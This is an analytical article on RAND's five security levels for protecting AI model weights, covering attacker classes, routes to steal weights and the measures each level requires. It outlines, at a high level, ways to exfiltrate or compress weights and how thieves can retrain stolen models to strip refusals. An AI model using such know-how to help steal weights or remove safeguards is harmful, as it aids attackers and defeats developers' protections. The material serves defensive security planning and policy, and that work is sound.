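# RAND's Security Levels for AI Model Weights as a Common Standard for AI Developers

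## Model weights, their theft, and what a technical standard needs

The RAND security levels are a five-step scale for rating how well a developer protects an advanced AI model from theft. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, published the scale in May 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest class of attacker that a developer could probably stop, from amateur hackers at SL1 to the top-priority operations of leading states at SL5. AI companies, lawmakers and policy analysts have since used the levels to discuss how secure a company is or should be. Whether the levels give them a common technical standard or only a common vocabulary depends on what a standard has to do and on what the levels are meant to protect, which is a model's weights.

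### What a thief gains

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a plan for combining them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. To answer a question, a computer converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights as the architecture specifies, and converts the result back into words. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and suitable hardware can run the model as well as the company that trained it.

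Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), in a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compared these with an estimate of less than half a cent for running a model on a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Reproducing the weights without stealing them takes chips, data and accumulated know-how. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

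A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Customers of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, which lets the developer filter requests and answers, keep logs, flag suspicious activity and shut down access. These controls run on the developer's side, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it, but the thief can change it by modifying the weights.

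Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show what can happen once weights leave a developer's control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks for policymakers, people with bad intentions can disable these models' safeguards by retraining them on harmful examples. The developer cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix. Theft of a closed model would be worse in some respects, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief lacks the reputation, customers and legal exposure that make a company careful. The thief could also pass an unrestricted version on to others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, adds that a rival country could wipe out years of technological lead by stealing the weights.

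RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irretrievable leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. Its report cited press coverage of Meta and Mistral, a French developer. In March 2023 The Verge reported that Meta's language model had leaked online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. Freely available models have long since overtaken both.

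Model weights can leak without being stolen by an outside attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

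AI companies have other secrets, but RAND focused on model weights for practical as well as strategic reasons. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run faster. Training data come largely from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer often doesn't have exclusive access to them.

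Weights are different because of their size and how people use them. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time, take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that nobody can memorise a file that large or read it out over the telephone. Moving it out of a data centre unnoticed is also harder than moving a few pages of notes. Staff and customers use the weights constantly, but hardly any of them need to read a full copy, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that lets people run the model and gives them no easy way to copy the weights.

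It is less certain how much protection the size of the weights provides. A commercial model has to stay online, so the developer cannot keep the weights offline. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines how to catch thieves who smuggle weights out through a model's output. In its account, the defender benefits from the size of the weights and the predictability of a model server's work, which is mostly matrix multiplication and handling text. The attacker benefits from the huge number of requests that users expect to make each day. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed much further than standard practice suggests if the thief is willing to repair the model afterwards. In their model of an attack, this could shorten the theft from months to days.

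None of this applies to a model whose developer has published its weights, because guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download the weights.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Closed models also differ in how much protection they need. A developer usually sets out how much is enough in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

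Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to strengthening its protections. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests whether a model is approaching a threshold, typically before release and often also during training and after release. If it is, the developer is supposed under the framework to tighten limits on what customers can do with the model. Those limits do little if someone steals the weights, so eleven of the twelve frameworks also cover weight security. The exception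 is the framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

Outsiders cannot easily judge a company's promise to secure its weights against sophisticated attackers once a model crosses a threshold. A legislator cannot tell from the promise which attackers the company has in mind, or what it would have to build to stop them, and the company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. RAND gave this as a reason for its report. RAND argued that for frameworks containing such promises to reduce risk and demonstrate responsibility, people inside and outside the company need a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. At the time, the frameworks often defined their steps by which attackers the company should be able to stop, but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them.

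Existing cybersecurity guidance did not fill the gap. The best-known general framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves each organisation to define its own security requirements, so two organisations can follow it in good faith and end up with very different ideas of robust security. RAND thought this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, when a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. It is harder to defend when the public would bear much of the damage. Grunewald and Gershovich argue that private firms are likely to spend too little on preventing breaches because they do not bear the full social cost. When they wrote, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In IAPS's view, such a standard would let companies credibly signal their security to investors, insurers and customers, and let governments write it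 into procurement and export rules.

### Five things a technical standard needs

For a stranger to rely on a company's claim that it meets a security standard, the standard and the institutions around it have to supply five things:

- agreed terms, so that two companies using the same word mean the same thing;
- stated requirements, so that a company knows what it has to do;
- a test method, so that two competent people checking the same system reach the same answer;
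- an assessor independent of the party assessed, because a company has every reason to mark its own work kindly;
- a consequence for failing, without which the other four are optional.

The payment card industry's standard illustrates all of these. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa released its first version in 2004 and formed a council to manage it, according to IBM's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard 4.0.1 (PCI DSS 4.0.1)*. The June 2024 version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), applies to everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data, from shops to banks.

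The definitions in PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, have practical effects. "Cardholder data" means the card number, the name, the expiry date and the service code. "Sensitive authentication data" means the contents of the magnetic stripe, the verification code and the PIN. A shop may store a card number if it makes the number unreadable, but it may not keep the verification code once the payment has gone through, even encrypted. Any business that handles card numbers has a "cardholder data environment" under these definitions, so it cannot argue that the standard does not apply to it.

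The council lists detailed requirements under twelve principal ones and gives a procedure for checking each detailed requirement. For example, passwords must contain both letters and digits and have at least twelve characters, or eight if the system cannot handle twelve. The assessor checks this by examining the system's configuration settings. For employees who have left, the assessor compares their accounts with the current access lists and interviews the responsible staff to verify that the former employees' smart cards have been returned or deactivated. Examining, observing and interviewing are the only methods the council defines. A control that a company has scheduled for a later date does not count as being in place.

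Most requirements come with a stated objective, and a company with mature risk management may choose to meet that objective in its own way. For passwords, the objective is that an attacker cannot confirm a guess by trying one possibility after another. This option gives the company more flexibility, but the assessor has to devise a test for its particular arrangement instead of using a ready-made one. The council warns that both documentation and checking will take more work. RAND's scale has the same trade-off, because the goal of stopping a given class of attacker comes first and the suggested measures are a starting point for reaching it.

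The PCI Security Standards Council qualifies outside firms to carry out assessments, but not every business has to hire one. Mastercard's *Site data protection merchant levels* requires a merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year to have an annual assessment that ends in a formal Report on Compliance. A merchant with between one and six million fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. Even this established scheme therefore requires more independence where a breach could do more damage. Its paperwork also partly solves the secrecy problem that AI developers face. A business may treat the full report as confidential because it describes the defences, but the short attestation that accompanies it is not sensitive, and the council expects service providers to show it to their customers.

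The council leaves it to the card brands and the acquirers, the banks that handle merchants' card payments, to decide who must comply. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) make compliance compulsory for merchants and their service providers, and give Mastercard sole discretion to interpret and enforce the programme. The consequences for a merchant that fails to comply depend on its contract. According to HALOCK, a security consultancy, a merchant that misses the agreed deadline for fixing the problems usually faces monthly fines or loses the ability to take cards. These penalties make the standard harder for merchants to ignore than a set of recommendations.

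The card standard sets a minimum, but a customer can't learn from it which attackers a compliant shop could keep out. RAND's levels are based on which attackers a developer could keep out. However, RAND published its lists of measures to inform security teams' decisions, and wrote that the lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

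## How RAND derived five levels from five classes of attacker

Each of RAND's levels refers to a class of attacker, so the scale depends on an estimate of what each class can do. Much of the evidence is secret, and RAND had to get a good part of it by asking people. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attack operations into five classes by their resources, listed the ways to steal model weights, estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and then defined one security level per class.

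Five of the six authors worked at RAND: Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Irregular's short summary of the work, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identifies him as the company's chief executive. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and Alstott had published an interim report with Jason Matheny in 2023. Nevo said at the time that he worried less about current models than about the next ones, which he thought could plausibly matter for national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That concern helps explain why a scale for private companies extends to the most determined operations of the most capable states.

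The team interviewed 32 experts, or 31 by the count in the report's conclusion:

- six government specialists in information security for national security;
- six prominent experts from the information security industry;
- eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies;
- six other senior staff from those companies;
- four independent AI experts who had previously worked at a frontier developer;
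- two specialists in insider threats, the danger from people with legitimate access.

Eighteen of the 32 therefore worked, or had worked, for a frontier developer. They knew the systems that needed protecting, but a demanding scale would mean more work for their current or former employers. The government specialists, who probably knew most about state attackers, made up less than a fifth of the group.

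### Five classes of operation

RAND classified operations by operational capacity (OC) rather than classifying hacker groups, so the same group can appear in more than one class. A capable criminal gang counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and as OC3 when it puts real effort into one victim. An intelligence agency's routine work is OC4, and only a handful of the highest-priority operations reach OC5.

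| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
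| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; for an insider, access but far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including intelligence work | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
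| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The figures are rough upper limits, and each class can do everything the classes below it can. The names are only examples, so where a name conflicts with the description of resources, the description takes precedence.

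The budget covers a single operation, so the two state classes are stronger than their budgets suggest. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a way of breaking into the Chrome browser, priced at $500,000. A state that already maintains such tools can use them repeatedly, so one more operation costs it much less. RAND also estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. According to a press report, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

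Insiders are hard to place on a scale of money and staff. A disgruntled senior researcher has far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate, but may already have access that the syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND put both in OC3 because it judged that robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, so a developer aiming for SL3 has to adopt both sets.

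### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

An attack vector is one distinct route by which an attacker could get at the weights, or at least closer to them. RAND listed 38 in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing login credentials;
- undermining the system that controls access;
- bypassing that system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers;
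- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, such as those with no internet connection;
- physical intrusion;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, which means working through people.

The list runs from tricking an employee to the military takeover of a site. Real attacks usually combine several vectors.

Nevo and colleagues included an attack vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system, and they found such evidence for the vast majority. They also included vectors that most of the experts who commented on them thought were new but likely, including several AI-specific ones. They included a small number of advanced techniques that had no public evidence because more than one expert said states had used them. Where direct evidence was missing, the report describes similar cases.

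The figure of 38 is approximate, because the total depends on how finely one divides the attacks. The report's summary gives "approximately 38", and the interim report gave 40, according to VentureBeat. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting the techniques behind AI models, includes a test for what counts as a separate vector. Each vector had to call for different defences from the others, and security professionals had to be able to tell it apart. The follow-up lists 44 vectors for techniques, most of them carried over from the 2024 list.

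The variety of attack vectors matters more to a developer than their number. In most cases, a weakness to a single vector is enough to compromise security, and spending more on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen from a forgotten, less protected copy.

### Putting a probability on each attack

RAND then scored each vector's feasibility for each of the five classes, giving 190 scores in all. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

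Two experts can disagree about whether an attack is feasible just because they are imagining different situations, so the team specified one. One operation from the class attacks one average technology company with only the widely available defences of SL1. If the attack bypasses a particular defence, the company is assumed to have it. The attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if more steps remain. The probability must account for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. For a mixed class such as OC3, the score refers to whichever member is best at that attack.

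A score of 5 therefore means that an attacker has a better than 80% chance of making useful progress by that route against a company with basic defences, not a better than 80% chance of stealing the weights.

The experts first gave their own estimates. The team then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts argued about the results. Each published score is a rough, rounded average of expert opinion, which Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass." It is not a mathematical average because some experts gave a range or a comment instead of a number.

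RAND disregarded any estimate that existing evidence directly contradicted. Its example is an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that has already carried it out several times. This rule is sensible, but it mostly removes estimates that understate what attackers can do. A documented attack can refute a claim that the attack is infeasible, but it is hard to think of public evidence that could refute an expert who believes a secretive state can carry it out.

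### An example: attacks through people

The five human intelligence vectors illustrate how the scores change from one class of attacker to the next. The scores are given here as the chances of success they represent. Bribery and extortion target people who already work for the developer. Candidate placement means getting the attacker's own person hired. Organisational leverage means putting pressure on the company as a whole, and the last vector uses access that the company has approved.

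| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribery | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extortion | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Candidate placement | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Organisational leverage | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Access the company has approved | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |

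A lone hacker, amateur or professional, is unlikely to succeed with any of these. At OC3, the chance of success with bribery or extortion rises from at most 20% to between 60% and 80%. This class includes syndicates with a million dollars, which can pay or threaten someone, and employees who are willing to help. Placing a candidate remains out of reach for OC3, but OC4 has a roughly even chance, as the first class whose staff include people with experience of intelligence work. For OC5, every vector in the category gets the top score of 5.

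Defence gets hard here because software updates and strong passwords do little against an employee with legitimate access. The developer has to limit what its own staff can do and watch for signs that one of them is working for someone else, without knowing how common the threat is. Human intelligence was one of the categories on which the experts' answers varied most, which the neat progression in the table doesn't show.

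The number of feasible attack vectors rises most sharply at OC3. RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. By that measure, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. States gain fewer new options than criminal syndicates do, but they are much more likely to succeed with the ones they have. Only two vectors score 5 for OC3, compared with nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5.

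The report gives inconsistent counts of the attack vectors that only states can use. The count is eight in the text and "about a dozen" in the summary, while nine vectors in the table of scores fit the description. The difference is small, but a company using the count to plan its defences would want to use the table.

### From attackers to levels

General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels, as the previous section described for NIST's. Nevo and colleagues chose an approach closer to that of narrower standards, such as those for industrial control systems and for cryptographic hardware and software, where the systems have enough in common for more specific guidance. They also wanted levels that would fit the safety frameworks AI companies were already writing. The result is one level for each class of attacker:

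- SL1: a system that can likely stop amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: a system that can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3: a system that can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4: a system that can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5: a system for which one could plausibly claim that it stops most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

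RAND put no number on "likely", although it gave every feasibility score a numerical range. It also put no number on "most", which appears in three of the five definitions. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, because a developer needs only a plausible case that its system stops attackers in that class.

A numerical probability would matter because attackers can try again. If a developer had a 90% chance of stopping any one OC4 operation, most people would call that likely, but its chance of stopping ten independent operations would be only about 35%. RAND mentions the effect of repeated attempts when it explains the feasibility scores. Because its definitions of the levels don't specify whether a developer has to withstand one operation or several years of them, two companies could both claim SL4 in good faith and mean quite different things.

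The scores helped RAND draw up the list of measures for each level, the RAND benchmark. A measure against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Under this rule, measures against bribery start at SL3 and measures against planted employees at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds to account for measures that affect one another and for the need for extra layers of protection in case one fails. The team writes that it adapted the lists to feedback and did not follow a strict formula.

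The scores estimate how attackers would fare against a company at SL1, so they cannot establish that a system with all the SL4 measures would stop an OC4 attacker. For better protected companies, Nevo and colleagues relied on the experts' general judgement, and the experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

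Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed this problem more directly in the follow-up. They asked 20 experts, ten in person and ten remotely, to answer yes or no on whether an attack was feasible and whether it could be countered. They converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared attack with defence to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This is a better way to check the link between measures and attackers, but they applied it to the protection of techniques, so it does not validate the 2024 lists for weights. The two reports' scores are also hard to compare, because a 4 in the 2024 report means a 60–80% chance of success, whereas a 4 in the follow-up presumably reflects how many experts said yes.

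### How much weight the estimates can bear

Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. There were 32 interviewees, so a score may represent the views of just a few people, and the table doesn't indicate how many. RAND responds that it encouraged the experts to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong, and that it never claimed they all agreed with the result. This approach would probably have caught obvious mistakes. But an expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the subject, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

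RAND reports that the experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but much less about physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific vectors. If agreement is any guide to accuracy, the scores are most reliable for the weaker attackers and least reliable for the states that the top levels are meant to stop.

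The choice of experts could also affect the results for states. At the 2026 follow-up, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as shielding a room against electronic eavesdropping, were necessary or worth the cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. An average of the two opinions depends on how many people from each background took part. In 2024, people with experience at frontier developers outnumbered the government specialists three to one.

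Secrecy is a harder problem, because nobody outside government can check a vector that is on the list because of expert testimony. Nevo and colleagues argue that the real threat is likely to be worse than their scores suggest. Attackers probably have methods that nobody has discovered yet, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone notices them, so an estimate from public cases alone would be too low. This is a good argument for caution, and most of the list rests on the report's hundreds of real examples rather than on testimony. But the scores for OC4 and OC5 are still hard to test, because public evidence would probably be lacking whether the experts are right or wrong. This is a drawback for a technical standard, since two competent assessors with different access to secret information could reach different answers about the same company.

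The five classes are also points on a continuum. Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND compressed all of this into a single scale. OC5's budget is a hundred times OC4's. An operation with 300 people and $100 million exceeds the limits of OC4 but falls far short of OC5, so a developer at SL4 does not claim to be able to stop it. RAND acknowledges the simplification and recommends that a company find the class that best fits the attacker it has in mind, look up the scores, and adjust its defences where that attacker differs from the class. This works for a security team planning its own defences, but it is less helpful to an outsider comparing two companies, who needs both to have assumed the same attacker.

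The scores are estimates of what was feasible in 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions of the classes and levels unchanged. The definitions fix each class's budget and staff, but what one person can do with $10,000 and a few weeks depends on the tools available. A developer that reached SL2 in 2024 could therefore have dropped below it since, without changing its own systems.

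## What each level requires

The definitions of SL1 to SL5 set security goals, but a security team also has to know what to buy, build and forbid to meet them. RAND's benchmarks list the measures that it estimated to be the minimum for each goal. The lists are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also carried out everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3. They cover the weights wherever the developer uses them, including in training, research and serving customers, as well as copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

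### SL1 and SL2: good practice, applied everywhere

A developer can meet much of SL1 by buying modern products. It stores the weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, whose data centres already have guards, and encrypts the weights as best it can. Only the relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records which account opened the weights and when. Employees log in with a password and a second factor, such as a code sent by text message, and get basic security training when they join. The developer checks the reputation of important software before adopting it, runs a firewall and antivirus software, and looks for flaws in its own systems at least once a year. RAND advises companies at this stage not to build their own security products, because doing so is more likely to add flaws than remove them. It considers SL1 sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

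At SL2, the developer applies the security fundamentals across the whole company. The weights may no longer be stored on laptops, only on servers, and a separate system protects the encryption keys. Employees can access the weights only through the internal network, using a physical security key. The developer records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit, and either prevents stray copies of the weights or regularly searches for them. It reviews its suppliers' security and sends its employees fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training. An accredited outside firm must try to break in before the developer considers the system secure.

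The SL2 measures are not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

### SL3: an attacker who may already be inside

From SL3 on, the developer has to assume attackers have access or abilities it did not expect. An attacker may be an employee, may have taken over an employee's computer, or may know of a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered.

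The developer now keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that it doesn't use for less secure work. Anyone coming from a public area must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the servers. Guards sweep the premises regularly, for example every hour for intruders and every month for hidden devices. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no outside service may have access to the weights.

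Every employee has a background check, and those with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. Employees also learn to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Suppliers that could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer itself. RAND applies this even to air conditioning suppliers. The hackers who stole customer data from the US retailer Target, for example, first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network.

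For monitoring, the developer combines automatic alarms with human checks of what goes in and out. It blocks customers who seem to be reconstructing the model from its answers, and frequently compares its security software with a protected reference copy to detect tampering. It also sets out decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it.

The simulated attacks also become much more serious. An elite outside team gets substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and an employee's login so it can act as an insider. The developer must also have two independent layers of defence, each able to hold even if an attacker has completely broken the other. The testers attack each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system fails the test.

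### SL4: little trust in ordinary software and hardware

The developer now physically separates the machines that hold the weights from everything else. It removes cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, blocks the USB ports, and keeps the machines away from windows and thin walls. RAND suspected that cloud providers' standard services could not meet these conditions.

Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. The weights stay encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, and the key never leaves that part. Only audited code may run there, and that code can output only the model's response. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks.

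Even two employees together cannot get to the machines without further approval, and the developer bans phones and laptops near the machines. People with direct access come under a programme comparable to the US programme for personnel who work with nuclear weapons. The developer also vets its investors, who might otherwise press it to weaken its security.

The hardware and software requirements are hard for one company to meet. Someone has to audit the source code of all hardware in the developer's devices, and RAND identified AI chips and network cards as a particularly large gap. Employees may run only approved applications. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the review because they depend on so much other software, so the developer would have to work hard to secure them or build its own.

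The monitoring logs travel over a one-way connection to a separate network, where an intruder cannot alter them. Any communication that doesn't match a small set of well-understood patterns raises an alarm. The outside team that tests the defenses by attacking them must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. To test the isolation, the developer runs a program inside the protected setup that constantly tries to copy itself and reach the internet.

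RAND also gives the security team a veto over product decisions that might undermine security, even where the change matters commercially.

### SL5: isolation, and parts that did not exist

At SL5, the developer keeps the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside special hardware that cannot release them. Several armed guards protect the site, and nobody may work on the system alone. Inspectors check for drill holes and replaced cables at regular intervals, such as weekly. Nobody can recover a lost encryption key, so the data it encrypted is lost permanently. Technicians may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault during an outage.

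Senior managers and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and help from counterintelligence specialists, which makes them harder to threaten or extort. The developer writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and chooses hardware similarly. Engineers prove mathematically that the most critical hardware components work as designed. On external connections, the hardware adds noise and delays so that an attacker can't infer secrets from timing or other physical traces. A dedicated team of top specialists tries to find unknown flaws before attackers do.

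Some measures return at several levels with stricter figures, many of which RAND offers only as examples:

| Measure | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time allowed for software updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | 2 days on personal devices, 7 on production systems, for critical updates | No new figure | No new figure |
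| Security team | Can be one person | Qualified people on call day and night | At least 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | Adds specialists who search for unknown flaws |
| Members with hands-on experience of state-level hackers | None required | None required | At least one | At least ten | No new figure |
| Independent layers of defence | None required | None required | Two | Four | Eight |

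The staffing figures do not always rise from one level to the next. A company with more than 2,000 employees already needs a security team of over 100 under the 5% rule at SL3. It would have to hire different people for SL4, but might not need a larger team.

### One control from SL1 to SL5: how people use the weights

The drawbacks of a higher level are easiest to see in the rules for using the weights. For example, a researcher may want to study what happens inside a model while it answers a question. At SL1, they can open the weights and run any program on them if they are in an authorised group. At SL2, they must work on a server and use a security key, but can still copy the weights to another server and use any tool there. The whole development team may have this access.

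That freedom ends at SL3. Not even authorised users may read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND recommends three alternatives:

- **Approved functions.** The security team certifies a small set of operations that are hard to misuse. Customers, for example, can only send text and receive text. Trusted researchers who train the model further get two more operations, one for running an input through the model and one for working backwards from its errors.
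- **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can leave it.
- **A sealed room.** Researchers can do anything with the weights on a computer that has no outside connections, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves the room.

Approved functions are hard to write because even limited outputs can reveal the weights. If a function returns a single weight, a thief can call it repeatedly until the copy is complete. Letting researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model's errors also exposes the weights, because an engineer can work them out from the scores. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, require full access to the weights and therefore break the SL3 rules. Researchers who use these tools have to rewrite them, accept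 an output limit or move to the sealed room.

At SL4, the output limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and hardware enforces it. The connections run through simple, specialised chips that accept requests to run the model, and to train it if necessary, but cannot run arbitrary code. Changes to the code that controls access take effect only after a delay, for example of at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice and block malicious ones. This means researchers can no longer get new functions the same day they need them.

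At SL5, research that needs direct access to the weights is done on the isolated network. Researchers must work there in person, accompanied by another authorised employee, and several people must approve anything that leaves. Customers cannot work this way, so RAND expects the models that serve them to run on a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules store cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. The new kind would hold the weights, run the model and fine-tune it, with no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It also left open how developers would copy weights to more devices as demand grew, or keep many chips synchronised during training.

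RAND also limits how many people can use the more flexible routes at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work in the sealed room, and 20 may make copies. Nevo explained the reason for such limits in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). If a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Giving them all full read access would leave an almost two-thirds chance of a leak, assuming that the employees decide independently and that anyone who tried to steal the weights would succeed. With 20 employees, the chance of a leak is still about one in three, which helps explain why RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy.

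The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that they cannot be secure unless access is cut to roughly the low tens of people, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts disagreed just as strongly about output limits. Some considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use without stopping a thief.

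RAND's example output limits are not very consistent with each other. For SL3, it suggests a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, but also a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. The SL4 example, 5% a year, would allow only 50 gigabytes for the same model. At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, which is also 600 a year, though several people have to review each transfer. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, since a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. If so, the 50 account holders at SL3 could together take enough in two months. Limiting output still makes sense, but a company could not simply adopt these figures as requirements, and RAND itself calls for more research on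 the SL4 threshold.

### What seemed feasible in 2024

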